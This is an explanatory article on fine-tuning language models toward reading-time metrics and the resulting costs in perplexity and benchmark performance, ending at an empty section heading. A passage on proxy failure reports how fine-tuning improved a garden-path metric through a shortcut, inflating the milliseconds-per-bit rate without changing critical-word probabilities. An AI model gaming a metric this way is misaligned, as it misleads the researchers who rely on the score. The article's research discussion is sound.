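# Fine-tuning a language model towards a narrow metric, and what it costs in perplexity and task performance

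## Proxy metrics, perplexity and task performance

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and gives a probability to every possible next word. Developers train it on a very large body of writing by adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, so that the words that actually follow get higher probabilities. A model with only this training is called a base model. Training it further, on new data or towards a new goal, is called fine-tuning. The fine-tuning stages that turn a base model into a chat assistant or a reasoning model are called post-training.

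Fine-tuning optimizes a measurable quantity, but developers often want qualities that have no direct measure, such as helpfulness or similarity to the way people read. They therefore train on a proxy metric, which is something measurable that stands in for the quality they want. A proxy metric can be very narrow, such as how closely a model's word probabilities track the time readers spend on each word. The model uses the same weights for everything else it does, so changing them to improve the score can make it worse in other ways. Researchers usually check for this by testing how well the model predicts ordinary text and performs other language tasks.

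### Surprisal and perplexity

The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it in its context:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and every further halving of the probability adds another. Suppose a model gives the sentence "The dog barked again" these (invented) probabilities:

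| Word | Probability in context | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| dog | 1/64 | 6 bits |
| barked | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| again | 1/32 | 5 bits |

The surprisals add up to 16 bits, or 4 bits per word. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, here 2^4 = 16. *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing* (Hao, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2020) explains perplexity as the average number of possibilities open to the model at each word, so a perplexity of 16 corresponds to a random choice among 16 equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. One word can greatly change the perplexity of a short text. If fine-tuning cut the probability of "barked" from 1/4 to 1/64 and left the other three probabilities unchanged, the average surprisal would rise to 5 bits and the perplexity would double to 32.

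Most models work on tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that much reading research relies on, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It splits "don't" into "don" and "'t", whereas the Penn Treebank, a standard annotated corpus in linguistics, splits it into "do" and "n't". To score a whole word, researchers add up the surprisals of its pieces. Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, object that a compression algorithm produces the pieces and that the rules for joining them into words vary from paper to paper.

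A larger vocabulary by itself raises perplexity, as Hao and colleagues point out, because the model must spread its probability over more words. This makes many comparisons between different models unreliable, but one model can still be compared before and after fine-tuning if the vocabulary and test text stay the same. Perplexity also depends on the text. Hao and colleagues measured 87.6 for GPT-2 on the Dundee Corpus, a set of British newspaper editorials with records of readers' eye movements, and other writing would give a different number.

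### Two downstream tasks

A downstream task tests something other than next-word prediction. A common choice for grammar is *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The two sentences in each pair are nearly identical, but only one is grammatical, as in "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". Researchers compute the probability the model gives to each full sentence and count a success when the grammatical one is more probable, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-2 scored 81.5% overall, and individual human judges scored 88.6%. GPT-2 scored 99.6% on matching words like "themselves" to their subjects, but 70.6% on the rules about which parts of a sentence a question word can come from. Scoring varies slightly between implementations. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large test suite, compares the log-probability per token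 instead of the total.

BLiMP scores and perplexity can change independently, because BLiMP depends only on which sentence in each pair is more probable. Fine-tuning could raise perplexity sharply by making both sentences a thousand times less probable, and the BLiMP score would stay the same. It could also make the ungrammatical sentence slightly more probable than the grammatical one in a few thousand pairs that were nearly tied, which would lower the BLiMP score but barely affect perplexity.

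*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a knowledge test of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. One question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, with the options 75, 76 (correct), 22 and 23. The prompt may begin with up to five solved questions, and it ends with "Answer:". The model's answer is whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on average. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and the team estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%, partly by educated guess.

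The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020. Several frontier models now score above 90%, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) records that the developers of newer ones, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, report no MMLU score. The test is no longer useful for comparing the best models, but it can still show whether a particular model lost some ability in fine-tuning, because only the change in that model's score matters.

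It is less clear what a drop in the score means. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed the answers of 1,000 open-weight models to 14,042 of the questions and concluded that the total mostly reflects retrieval of facts and not reasoning. But in their data, a model's ability in science and mathematics correlated at 0.965 with its ability in the other subjects, which makes the split look modest. A simpler reason to interpret the total with care is that only 3,153 of those questions are in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so a model that lost 10 points there and nothing elsewhere would drop by little more than 2 points overall.

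### Changing the weights, and measuring the change

In full fine-tuning, training starts from the base model's weights and may change every one of them. After each batch of examples the procedure works out, for each weight, which direction of change would improve the objective, and takes a small step that way. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed in *LoRA*, leaves the original weights frozen. Next to a weight matrix W₀ it places the product of two thin matrices, and training touches only those:

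W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, B might have 1,000 rows and 4 columns, and A 4 rows and 1,000 columns. Training then adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of a million. The shared dimension, here 4, is the rank. B starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly like the base model. Subtracting BA after training recovers the base model. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method could cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000. It performed about as well as full fine-tuning or better on the models tested.

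Training only a small number of parameters does not guarantee a small change in behaviour. The matrix product that LoRA adds to a weight matrix acts on every input that passes through it, whatever the text is about. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much LoRA protects a present-day model from forgetting, the loss of abilities it had before fine-tuning.

KL divergence measures the change directly in the model's output. For a base model with next-word probabilities p and a fine-tuned one with probabilities q, it is

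KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) · log₂ [p(w) / q(w)]

where the sum runs over all possible next words w. Take a context in which only two words can follow, "barked" and "slept". The base model gives each 1/2. After fine-tuning, "barked" has 1/4 and "slept" 3/4. The divergence is ½·log₂(2) + ½·log₂(2/3), which comes to 0.5 − 0.29, or 0.21 bits. Had fine-tuning pushed "barked" down to 1/16, it would have been 1.05 bits. Identical distributions give zero. Swapping p and q generally gives a different value, so papers have to state the direction.

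In this direction, the divergence is the average extra surprisal per word that the fine-tuned model shows on text drawn from the base model. That explains the usual safeguard, the KL penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the score during training. A change to the weights then improves the objective only if it raises the score by more than it raises the penalty. A large multiple keeps the model close to the base model but leaves less room for the metric to improve.

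### Measurements of people as a target

A psychometric objective is a training target made from measurements of people, such as reading times, eye movements, brain recordings or choices in a psychology experiment. Chat assistants also learn from human data, but typically from judgements of which of two answers is better. A reading time is a number of milliseconds, not a comparison between two answers, so it needs a different kind of objective. In the best-known case, *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 on how long readers' eyes rested on each word.

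Surprisal theory, proposed by John Hale in 2001 and developed by Roger Levy in 2008, links such records to a language model. It holds that the effort of processing a word rises linearly with the word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, so less expected words take longer to read. In an example from the review *Prediction in reading*, a drop in probability from 0.1 to 0.05 should slow a reader as much as a drop from 1 to 0.5. If effort were linear in probability instead, the first drop would have only a tenth of the effect of the second. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, compared possible relationships between probability and reading time on six datasets with more than 2.2 million data points in all. Their statistical model could fit almost any curve, and a logarithmic one fit best.

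The theory concerns the reader's own surprisal, which nobody can observe. Researchers can estimate it by asking people to guess the next word and counting how many get it right, but about 25 guesses per word, as in one dataset for the Dundee Corpus, are too few to distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand. That difference is large on a logarithmic scale. Researchers therefore use a language model's surprisal instead and check how well it predicts reading times.

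The name for the quality of that prediction is psychometric predictive power, and its usual score is delta log-likelihood. A researcher fits two regressions to the same reading times. The first, the baseline, uses only properties that matter whatever the context, typically a word's length and how common it is. The second has surprisal as well. The score is the average gain per word:

ΔLL = (1/N) Σᵢ [ log f(yᵢ | controlsᵢ, surprisalᵢ) − log f(yᵢ | controlsᵢ) ]

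Here yᵢ is the reading time of word i, N is the number of words, and f is the probability density that the fitted regression gives to that time, based on a bell curve centred on its prediction. Suppose a reader spends 250 milliseconds on a word, for which the baseline predicted 230 and the regression with surprisal predicted 245, and both curves have a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. The gain on this word is (20² − 5²) / (2 × 50²), or 0.075 nats (the nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit). A positive gain means that adding surprisal improved the prediction.

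*On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models for Human Real-Time Comprehension* (Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) averages the score over words in this way, using words held out from the fitting. Averaging makes corpora of different sizes comparable, and the held-out words guard against a regression that fits noise. Other papers report the score differently. Hao and colleagues give totals for a whole corpus, such as 332.7 for GPT-2 on one eye-movement measure, while Kiegeland and colleagues plot averages in hundredths of a nat.

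### Proxy failure and side cost

Training on a proxy can go wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse. A proxy failure occurs when the proxy stops tracking what it stands for, so the score rises without a real improvement. A side effect occurs when the proxy improves as intended but other abilities get worse. The main subject here is side effects, with proxy failures included where experiments have shown them.

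In preliminary runs for *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning could improve their metric through a shortcut. They were fine-tuning GPT-2 on sentences that mislead readers partway through, so that its surprisal would account for the long pause at the critical word, where the misreading becomes apparent. Their procedure estimated the number of milliseconds per bit of surprisal from the ordinary words, then applied that rate to the critical words. Training lowered surprisal on the ordinary words, which raised the rate. Suppose those words originally spanned 10 bits of surprisal and 30 milliseconds of reading time, a rate of 3 milliseconds per bit. If training reduced the span to 5 bits, the rate would become 6, and the predicted delay for a critical word at 12 bits would rise from 36 to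 72 milliseconds, although the word's own probability had not changed. To prevent this, the team added a penalty for moving the rate away from its starting value.

In *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, Cotterell (2026) proves that, under mild conditions, for any pattern of reading difficulty, some language model fits it. A close fit to reading times therefore cannot by itself show that a model's expectations resemble a reader's. Such a model gives each possible next word a probability proportional to e^(−d), where d is the word's difficulty. With two possible words of difficulty 1 and 2, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and the surprisals are 0.31 and 1.31 nats. Each surprisal is the original difficulty minus the same constant, which the regression absorbs.

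The proof shows what is possible for someone who already knows how difficult every word is in every context. A model fine-tuned on a few thousand reading times doesn't have that information, so success on different texts is evidence that it has learned something general about reading times. Cotterell thinks the further claim that it has learned the reader's expectations needs independent support, for example from what psychologists know about the limits of memory.

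More reading data can expose a proxy failure, but detecting side effects requires separate tests, such as a test of whether the model has become worse at grammar. Kiegeland and colleagues tested GPT-2's grammar with BLiMP and found that as the model got better at predicting the reading times of held-out words, its BLiMP accuracy fell slightly and its perplexity rose.

Part of a rise in perplexity may come from meeting the fine-tuning target rather than from damage to the model. If people predict the next word less well than the model does, a model that matched them perfectly would have to get worse at predicting text.

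## Model quality and human-likeness in models not trained for it

Researchers can look for signs of such a conflict without fine-tuning. They take models not trained on reading times and compare each model's perplexity with the psychometric predictive power of its surprisal. Among small models, those with lower perplexity also predicted reading times better, but among larger models the relationship reversed.

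### Small models

Goodkind and Bicknell (2018), in *Predictive power of word surprisal for reading times*, compared n-gram models with LSTMs. An n-gram model estimates a word's probability from counts of short word sequences. A bigram model uses only the previous word, and a 5-gram model uses the previous four. An LSTM is an older kind of neural network that processes a text word by word and keeps a running memory of it. The lower a model's perplexity, the more its surprisal improved the prediction of reading times, and the relationship was nearly linear.

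Wilcox and colleagues tested this on more than two dozen models: 5-gram models, LSTMs, networks that also learn the grammatical structure of each sentence, and small transformers. They trained the models on four nested samples of one corpus, the largest with 42 million tokens. The reading data came from the Dundee Corpus and two sets of self-paced reading, in which people press a button to reveal each word. Because vocabulary size affects perplexity, they compared only models with the same vocabulary. Models with lower perplexity tended to have higher delta log-likelihood, although for the largest training sample the effect fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

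Perplexity did not fully explain how well the models predicted reading times. On the Dundee Corpus, 5-gram models trained on the smaller samples had about twice the perplexity of the neural networks but made better predictions on average. The team also gave each model 34 grammar tests. After they accounted for perplexity, the scores had no significant relationship with the fit to reading times.

### The reversal

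Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, examined 17 ready-made models from three families: four sizes of GPT-2, five of GPT-Neo and eight of OPT, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters. Within a family, the models differ mainly in size. The study used two sets of reading data. The Natural Stories Corpus provided self-paced reading times from 181 people for ten stories. The Dundee Corpus provided ten readers' go-past durations, which run from when the eyes first land on a word until they move beyond it, including any looking back.

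In all three model families and on both corpora, the smallest model predicted reading times best, and each larger one did worse. Lower perplexity went with poorer predictions. The trend was statistically significant in five of the six combinations of family and corpus.

The older findings were sound. Oh and Schuler tested the models of Wilcox and colleagues with the same procedure and found that these models generally predicted reading times less well than the larger, ready-made ones. This suggested that the fit to reading times improves with a model's quality up to a point and then worsens.

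To find that point, Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, used eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, whose developers had saved the weights at many points during training. All eight were trained on the same batches of text in the same order, with about 2.1 million tokens per step for 143,000 steps. Most fitted reading times best after 1,000 steps, or about two billion tokens, less than 1% of the full run. At that stage the fit did not vary systematically with model size, but by the end of training larger models fitted worse.

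This fits the early findings well. The largest training sample that Wilcox and colleagues used held about 40 million tokens, a fiftieth of two billion, so their models' fit was probably still improving. Oh and Schuler found that size matters too. They trained eight smaller models, the largest of which matched the smallest Pythia in size. Some of the smallest reached their best fit later, at about 2,000 steps, and then held steady. At the end of training, a two-layer model marked the turning point. Smaller models were too limited to predict as readers do, and among larger ones, lower perplexity meant a poorer fit. The peak at two billion tokens is approximate, since including word frequency in the regression could move it.

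### Rare words and names

Oh and Schuler found that as models grew, the prediction of reading times deteriorated most on names, followed by other nouns and adjectives. After "Elvis", a large model gives "Presley" a very high probability, so the word's surprisal is very low and the regression predicts a short reading time. But people tend to slow down at names, which earlier studies attribute to the associations that a name calls up. On these groups of words, average surprisal typically differed by more than 2 bits between the smallest and the largest model of a family.

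The error then spreads to other words through the regression. When surprisals are lower overall, the regression fits a higher rate of milliseconds per bit, much as in the shortcut that Yoshida and colleagues had to block. Small and large models assign similar surprisals to words such as "might" and "could", differing by less than 1 bit on average, so the higher rate makes the predicted reading times for these words too long. Oh and Schuler found such overpredictions for modal verbs and conjunctions.

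Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, connected the effects of model size and training data. Across four families of models and four corpora, the reversal was strongest on the least frequent words. All the models learned to predict rare words late in training, and the larger ones learned to predict them more accurately. A model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens has seen many rare words far more often than any reader has. Making such a model more like a reader would therefore raise its perplexity mainly on rare words.

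### What changes at the peak

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, doubt that the number of tokens matters in itself. They attribute the peak to a phase transition, a short stretch of training in which some attention heads become specialised. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier words. Some of the specialised heads detect when a sequence repeats and raise the probability of whatever followed it earlier in the text. Others link words that are grammatically related, such as a verb and its subject.

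The effects of token count and the phase transition are hard to separate within a single model family such as Pythia. Aoyama and Wilcox therefore also trained tiny GPT-2-type models with different batch sizes, which changes the amount of text at which the transition occurs. The fit peaked at amounts of text ranging over about three orders of magnitude, but in three of four reading corpora the peak stayed close to the transition. The exception was MECO, which has known data errors.

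The timing could be a coincidence, so they ran two further tests. They switched off attention heads one at a time, expecting the fit to improve most when they removed the specialised ones. In more than half of the model versions, a head's specialisation did not correlate significantly with the effect of removing it, and no correlation remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. They then trained two-layer models with a penalty on the specialised attention patterns. Penalising the grammatical patterns generally improved the fit at the end of training, while penalising the copying patterns had mixed results. In many of these models the fit still declined after its peak, but less steeply.

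The grammatical penalty made the models' surprisal more human-like, but it also made them worse at grammar, as measured by BLiMP. Because the penalty acted on attention and not directly on the fit between surprisal and human data, the two changes may be separate effects of it.

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, instead propose an explanation based on how people read. The eyes usually leave a word after less than 250 milliseconds, and the brain has to start planning that movement well before then. Michaelov and Levy think this leaves too little time to base a prediction on everything read so far. If so, reading times would mostly reflect simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it.

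They first computed n-gram surprisal from six collections of text, ranging from tens of billions to trillions of tokens, and compared it with readers' eye movements on short passages. Word frequency and bigram surprisal generally correlated best with reading times, and surprisal based on longer sequences did progressively worse. Using a larger collection did not weaken the correlation for frequency or bigrams, so more data alone does not make a predictor less human-like.

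Next they took versions of Pythia saved throughout training and measured how strongly each version's surprisal correlated with bigram surprisal and with reading times. The two correlations rose and fell together. They repeated this with two other model families and with recordings of 14 people reading a novel. For first-pass duration, the time spent on a word before the eyes first leave it, the two correlations were themselves correlated at 0.967 or higher in every case.

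These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that rise early in training and then fall will correlate closely, whatever the reason. The study also used plain correlations, whereas delta log-likelihood is usually calculated after allowing for word length and frequency. Part of the advantage of n-gram-like models may therefore reflect the fact that people read common words quickly. Michaelov and Levy do not claim that readers use only n-grams, and they point out that stronger language models better predict some other measures of language processing.

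Their account is compatible with a phase transition. Attention heads that use a passage from much earlier in the text would move a model's predictions away from n-gram statistics. If reading times reflect those statistics, the predictions would also fit reading times less well.

### Human-like predictions inside large models

All these studies took surprisal from a model's final output. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, argue that this makes large models look less human-like than they are. A transformer processes text in layers, each of which revises a list of numbers representing the context, and a final step converts the last list into word probabilities. With the logit lens, researchers apply that final step directly to the list from an earlier layer. Kuribayashi and colleagues did this with 21 models of up to 66 billion parameters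 and 15 sets of human data. When they took inner layers into account, large models fitted the data as well as small ones or better.

The best depth depended on the task. The table gives delta log-likelihood for four of the datasets, on the scale used by Kuribayashi and colleagues. In the Maze task, readers see two words at each point and choose the one that continues the sentence.

| Human measure | First fifth of the layers | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
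|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze duration, Dundee Corpus | 16.49 | 17.41 | 10.44 |
| Self-paced reading, Natural Stories | 23.59 | 21.16 | 7.11 |
| Self-paced reading, filler sentences from an experiment | 7.37 | 15.31 | 15.75 |
| Maze task, Natural Stories | 1.63 | 8.22 | 31.81 |

On the Natural Stories texts, early layers fitted self-paced reading best, while the last layers were far better for the slower, more deliberate Maze task. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that early layers correspond to fast, shallow stages of human processing and later layers to slower ones. The filler sentences do not follow this pattern. The six datasets on the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, do not all follow it either, since the earliest layers fitted two of them best.

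A model with 64 layers has more chances of a good match than one with six, but the broad differences between early and late layers make it unlikely that chance matches in a few layers produced the whole result.

In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) predicted reading times from a layer's full list of numbers rather than from a single surprisal value. In English, the early layers predicted first-fixation duration and gaze duration better than surprisal did. Surprisal was better for total reading time, which includes returns to a word. In Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish, surprisal and other single-number measures were often as good as the full lists or better.

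The reversal remains, because the output of a large model still fits reading times poorly. But a large model seems to contain something close to a reader's expectations in its early layers and to improve on them in later ones. Early layers usually predict the next word less accurately because the training objective applies to the final output. A researcher who only wants human-like surprisal may be able to get it from those early layers without changing any weights, and so without making the model worse.

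### Post-training and human choices

The models discussed so far were almost all base models. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, studied a much wider range of behaviour than reading. They found that post-training made models less human-like, even though it draws on people's judgements.

Their dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and 25,906,599 responses. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, from the instructions to the last response. In one experiment, people saw words such as "seaplane" and "westscheme" and pressed one key if the word existed in English and another if it did not. The researchers fed the transcripts to a model and recorded the probability it gave to each response the person made. The score is the average negative log-likelihood,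 or surprisal, of the human responses, so lower is better. The best model, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, scored 1.557. In natural logarithms, that is equivalent to giving every human response a probability of about 0.21.

The team compared base models with their post-trained versions using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. In the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, instruction-tuned models, which have learned to follow requests, were worse than their base models by 0.11 on average. Reasoning models were worse by 0.14 and models with added vision by 0.07. These effects are small, since even 0.2 counts as small by convention, but they were consistent, and the base model did better in almost every direct comparison.

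The gap has also grown in instruction-tuned Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Meanwhile, the base models kept getting better at predicting people. These models all come from one developer, so the trend may partly reflect changes in that company's post-training.

A possible explanation is that post-training makes a model's output more deterministic. Suppose 70% of people choose the left-hand option in some task. A base model that gives this option a probability of 0.7 gets an average score of 0.61. A post-trained model that gives it 0.95 gets 0.93, which is much worse, because it gives only 0.05 to the option that the other 30% choose. Both models' most likely answer still matches 70% of the responses. If greater certainty were the whole explanation, post-trained models would match people's choices as often as base models do. Binz and colleagues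 tested this on experiments with a fixed set of options and found that post-trained models matched people less often, so some of their most likely answers must have changed. Greater certainty could still account for part of the gap in the main score.

The test format doesn't explain the gap either. The team gave the models plain transcripts, but the instruction-tuned models did even worse in the chat format they were trained on. Giving a model a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details made almost no difference, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02.

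The loss of human-likeness was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's shortcuts and biases from human writing, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. Here, fine-tuning makes the model more useful but damages its resemblance to people as a side effect. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human choices, predicted people's behavior better than its base model did, so fine-tuning does not always cause this damage.

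Larger base models resembled people less in the reading studies, but newer base models resembled them more in Psych-201. Predicting text well therefore does not make a model less human-like in general. It may do so only for reading times, which depend on split-second processing of single words.

### Instruction tuning and reading times

The earlier reading research that Binz and colleagues cite in support of their result is more mixed than the citation suggests. *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin, 2023) measured 26 models on the Dundee and Natural Stories corpora, including five pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The table gives the perplexity of the paired models and the fit of their surprisal, again on the paper's own scale. The perplexities are high partly because the models saw only the current sentence as context.

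| Model | Perplexity, Dundee: base → tuned | Fit, Dundee: base → tuned | Fit, Natural Stories: base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 76.40 → 153.46 | 10.33 → 8.97 | 6.41 → 7.07 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 75.28 → 123.35 | 9.44 → 9.13 | 5.44 → 5.93 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 78.28 → 112.07 | 8.21 → 8.67 | 4.51 → 5.60 |
| Falcon 7B | 97.86 → 131.53 | 9.08 → 11.18 | 7.61 → 8.54 |
| Falcon 40B | 77.72 → 92.53 | 8.53 → 9.06 | 5.35 → 5.49 |

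Instruction tuning raised perplexity in every pair, but surprisal's fit to reading times improved in eight of the ten comparisons. The paper concludes that tuning often hurts the fit, largely based on its other measures. Two of these were forms of entropy, which describe how uncertain the model is before the word appears. When entropy replaced surprisal, the fit worsened in 13 of 20 comparisons. Two GPT-3.5 models also fitted worse than the largest GPT-3 model in the study, though they were not tuned versions of exactly that model.

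Kuribayashi and colleagues noticed that LLaMA-2 tended to lose and Falcon to gain. They suspect the difference comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. LLaMA-2's developers used this method and Falcon's did not. But the two families also differ in architecture and training data, so the comparison cannot show whether the method caused the difference.

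In *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023) compared 17 instruction-tuned models with the eight T5 and LLaMA models they were derived from. Instruction tuning improved the prediction of brain activity, recorded with fMRI while people read or listened, by 6.2% on average. But for half of the models, it left the correlation with self-paced reading times unchanged or lowered it. The team used each model's best-fitting layer to predict brain activity, but used the final output, where large models do worst, for reading times. Kuribayashi and colleagues believe that this kind of difference in method explains much of the apparent disagreement between brain and reading data.

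### Which quantity drives the other

More text, more parameters or a new training objective can change a model's perplexity and its fit to reading times separately, so the two can correlate even if neither affects the other. The direction of the correlation also depends on which models a study includes. It reversed between models trained on up to 42 million tokens and models trained on hundreds of billions.

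Higher perplexity does not in itself make surprisal more human-like, because a model can become worse at predicting text in many ways, few of which make it err on the same words as a reader. Instruction tuning, for example, can raise perplexity without improving the fit by a corresponding amount. After tuning, LLaMA-2 7B had a perplexity of 153 on the Dundee Corpus, about the same as the 151 of the base model OPT 2.7B, but its fit was 8.97, compared with 9.52 for OPT. Kuribayashi and colleagues drew a line through the results of all the base models to show the expected fit at each perplexity. The instruction-tuned models fell below this line in 32 of 34 comparisons, across different measures and both corpora.

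Making a model's surprisal more human-like could raise or lower its perplexity. The findings on rare words suggest that it would raise perplexity in a large model. But perplexity would fall if the fit to reading times improved on words that the model predicts less well than people do. Early in training, fit and perplexity do improve together. Comparing finished models cannot show which effect would be larger if a single model were fine-tuned to fit reading times. That takes an experiment that changes the fit directly and then measures perplexity, as Kiegeland and colleagues did with GPT-2.

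## Training GPT-2 to predict reading times

Kiegeland and colleagues fine-tuned the small (117 million parameters), medium (345 million) and large (762 million) versions of GPT-2 so that each model's surprisal would fit reading times better. Their larger aim was to approximate the reader's expectations.

In the objective that Kiegeland and colleagues designed, GPT-2 can influence the predicted reading time only through surprisal. A model trained to output reading times directly can use anything it represents about a word, including its length, so its accuracy does not test whether expectations affect reading. Hollenstein, Pirovano and colleagues (2021) trained models this way in *Multilingual Language Models Predict Human Reading Behavior*. They used BERT and XLM, two families of transformers that learn by filling in missing words, and added an output layer that gave eight eye-movement measures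 for each word. On English and Dutch texts, the predictions were off by less than 10% of the scale on average.

### The objective

The objective starts from a linear regression that predicts how long readers spend on each word:

predicted time = b₀ + b₁ · surprisal + b₂ · unigram surprisal + b₃ · length

GPT-2 supplies the surprisal. Unigram surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's frequency, regardless of context, and comes from the wordfreq software package. Length is the number of characters. The coefficient b₁ is in milliseconds per bit.

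For a batch of N words, let ψ be the list of measured times, β the list of coefficients, and X a table with one row per word and one column per predictor. A column of ones provides b₀. The mean squared error of the regression is

(1/N) ‖ψ − Xβ‖²

To find the coefficients with the smallest error, one takes the derivative with respect to β and sets it to zero. This gives XᵀXβ = Xᵀψ, which has the solution

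β* = (XᵀX + ρI)⁻¹ Xᵀψ

Without the term ρI, this is ordinary least squares. XᵀX has no inverse if one predictor is an exact linear combination of the others or if the batch has fewer words than coefficients. The team therefore added ρ = 0.00001 to each diagonal entry of XᵀX, which makes the method a ridge regression. A value this small normally has almost no effect on the coefficients.

The reward for GPT-2 is the negative of the error at these best coefficients:

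reward(θ) = −(1/N) ‖ψ − X_θ β*_θ‖²

θ is the weights of GPT-2. The surprisal column of X depends on θ, so the best coefficients do too. The baseline regression leaves out surprisal and so does not depend on θ, which means that raising the reward on a set of words also raises the delta log-likelihood on those words.

Each step from the weights to the reward is a formula that a computer can differentiate. The weights determine the probabilities, the probabilities determine the surprisals, and the surprisals determine the coefficients and the error. The training program can therefore calculate the gradient, which is the change in reward for a small change in each weight, including any change that comes about through the coefficients. That indirect part is almost zero, because the error is already at its minimum at β* and a small shift in the coefficients barely alters it. What remains for each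 word i is a simple expression:

∂reward/∂surprisalᵢ = (2/N) · b₁ · (measured timeᵢ − predicted timeᵢ)

Suppose a sentence has 20 words and b₁ is 3 milliseconds per bit. Readers spend 250 milliseconds on one word, and the regression predicts 220. The expression is then (2/20) × 3 × 30 = 9. Because it is positive, training makes the word less probable, which raises its surprisal. If readers had spent only 190 milliseconds, the result would be −9 and training would make the word more probable. GPT-2 cannot adjust each word separately, since all its predictions depend on the same weights. A change that helps on many training words may therefore also help on new ones.

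The reward depends only on the probabilities of the words that occur in the text. If training makes "barked" less probable after "The dog", other words must become more probable, but the reward doesn't depend on which ones. A KL penalty would restrict such changes. The team tested one separately, but the main results come from training without it.

### Comparison with direct preference optimization

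Kiegeland and colleagues took the general approach from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training chat assistants. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) for data in which people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers had usually used such data to train a separate reward model to score answers, then used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to make the language model produce answers with high scores.

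The usual way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, it gives the probability that a person prefers the first as

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

DPO does not need the separate reward model. For any scoring rule r and any penalty strength c, there is a formula for the language model that best balances a high score against the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues solved this formula for the score:

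r(answer) = c · log [ p(answer) / p_start(answer) ] + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here p is the probability that the trained model assigns to the answer, and p_start is the probability that the starting model assigned to it. Both answers have the same prompt, so the last term cancels in r₁ − r₂. The Bradley–Terry probability then depends only on the two language models, and developers can train the model directly to make people's choices probable. Suppose c is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other. The difference in score is 0.5 × (ln 2 + ln 2), or 0.69, and the predicted probability of the person's choice is 2/3, up from 1/2 before training.

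The reading-time objective also expresses a statistical model of human data in terms of the language model, so that a single round of training fits both. Here the statistical model is a linear regression instead of Bradley–Terry.

The KL penalty also enters the two objectives differently. In DPO, the penalty is part of the derivation, and the starting model's probabilities appear in every term of the objective. In the reading-time objective, the exact solution covers only the regression coefficients, and the penalty is a separate term that researchers can leave out. Without it, only the low learning rate and the limited number of steps keep GPT-2 near its starting point. Kiegeland and colleagues suggest future work could derive a version closer to DPO.

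### The three corpora

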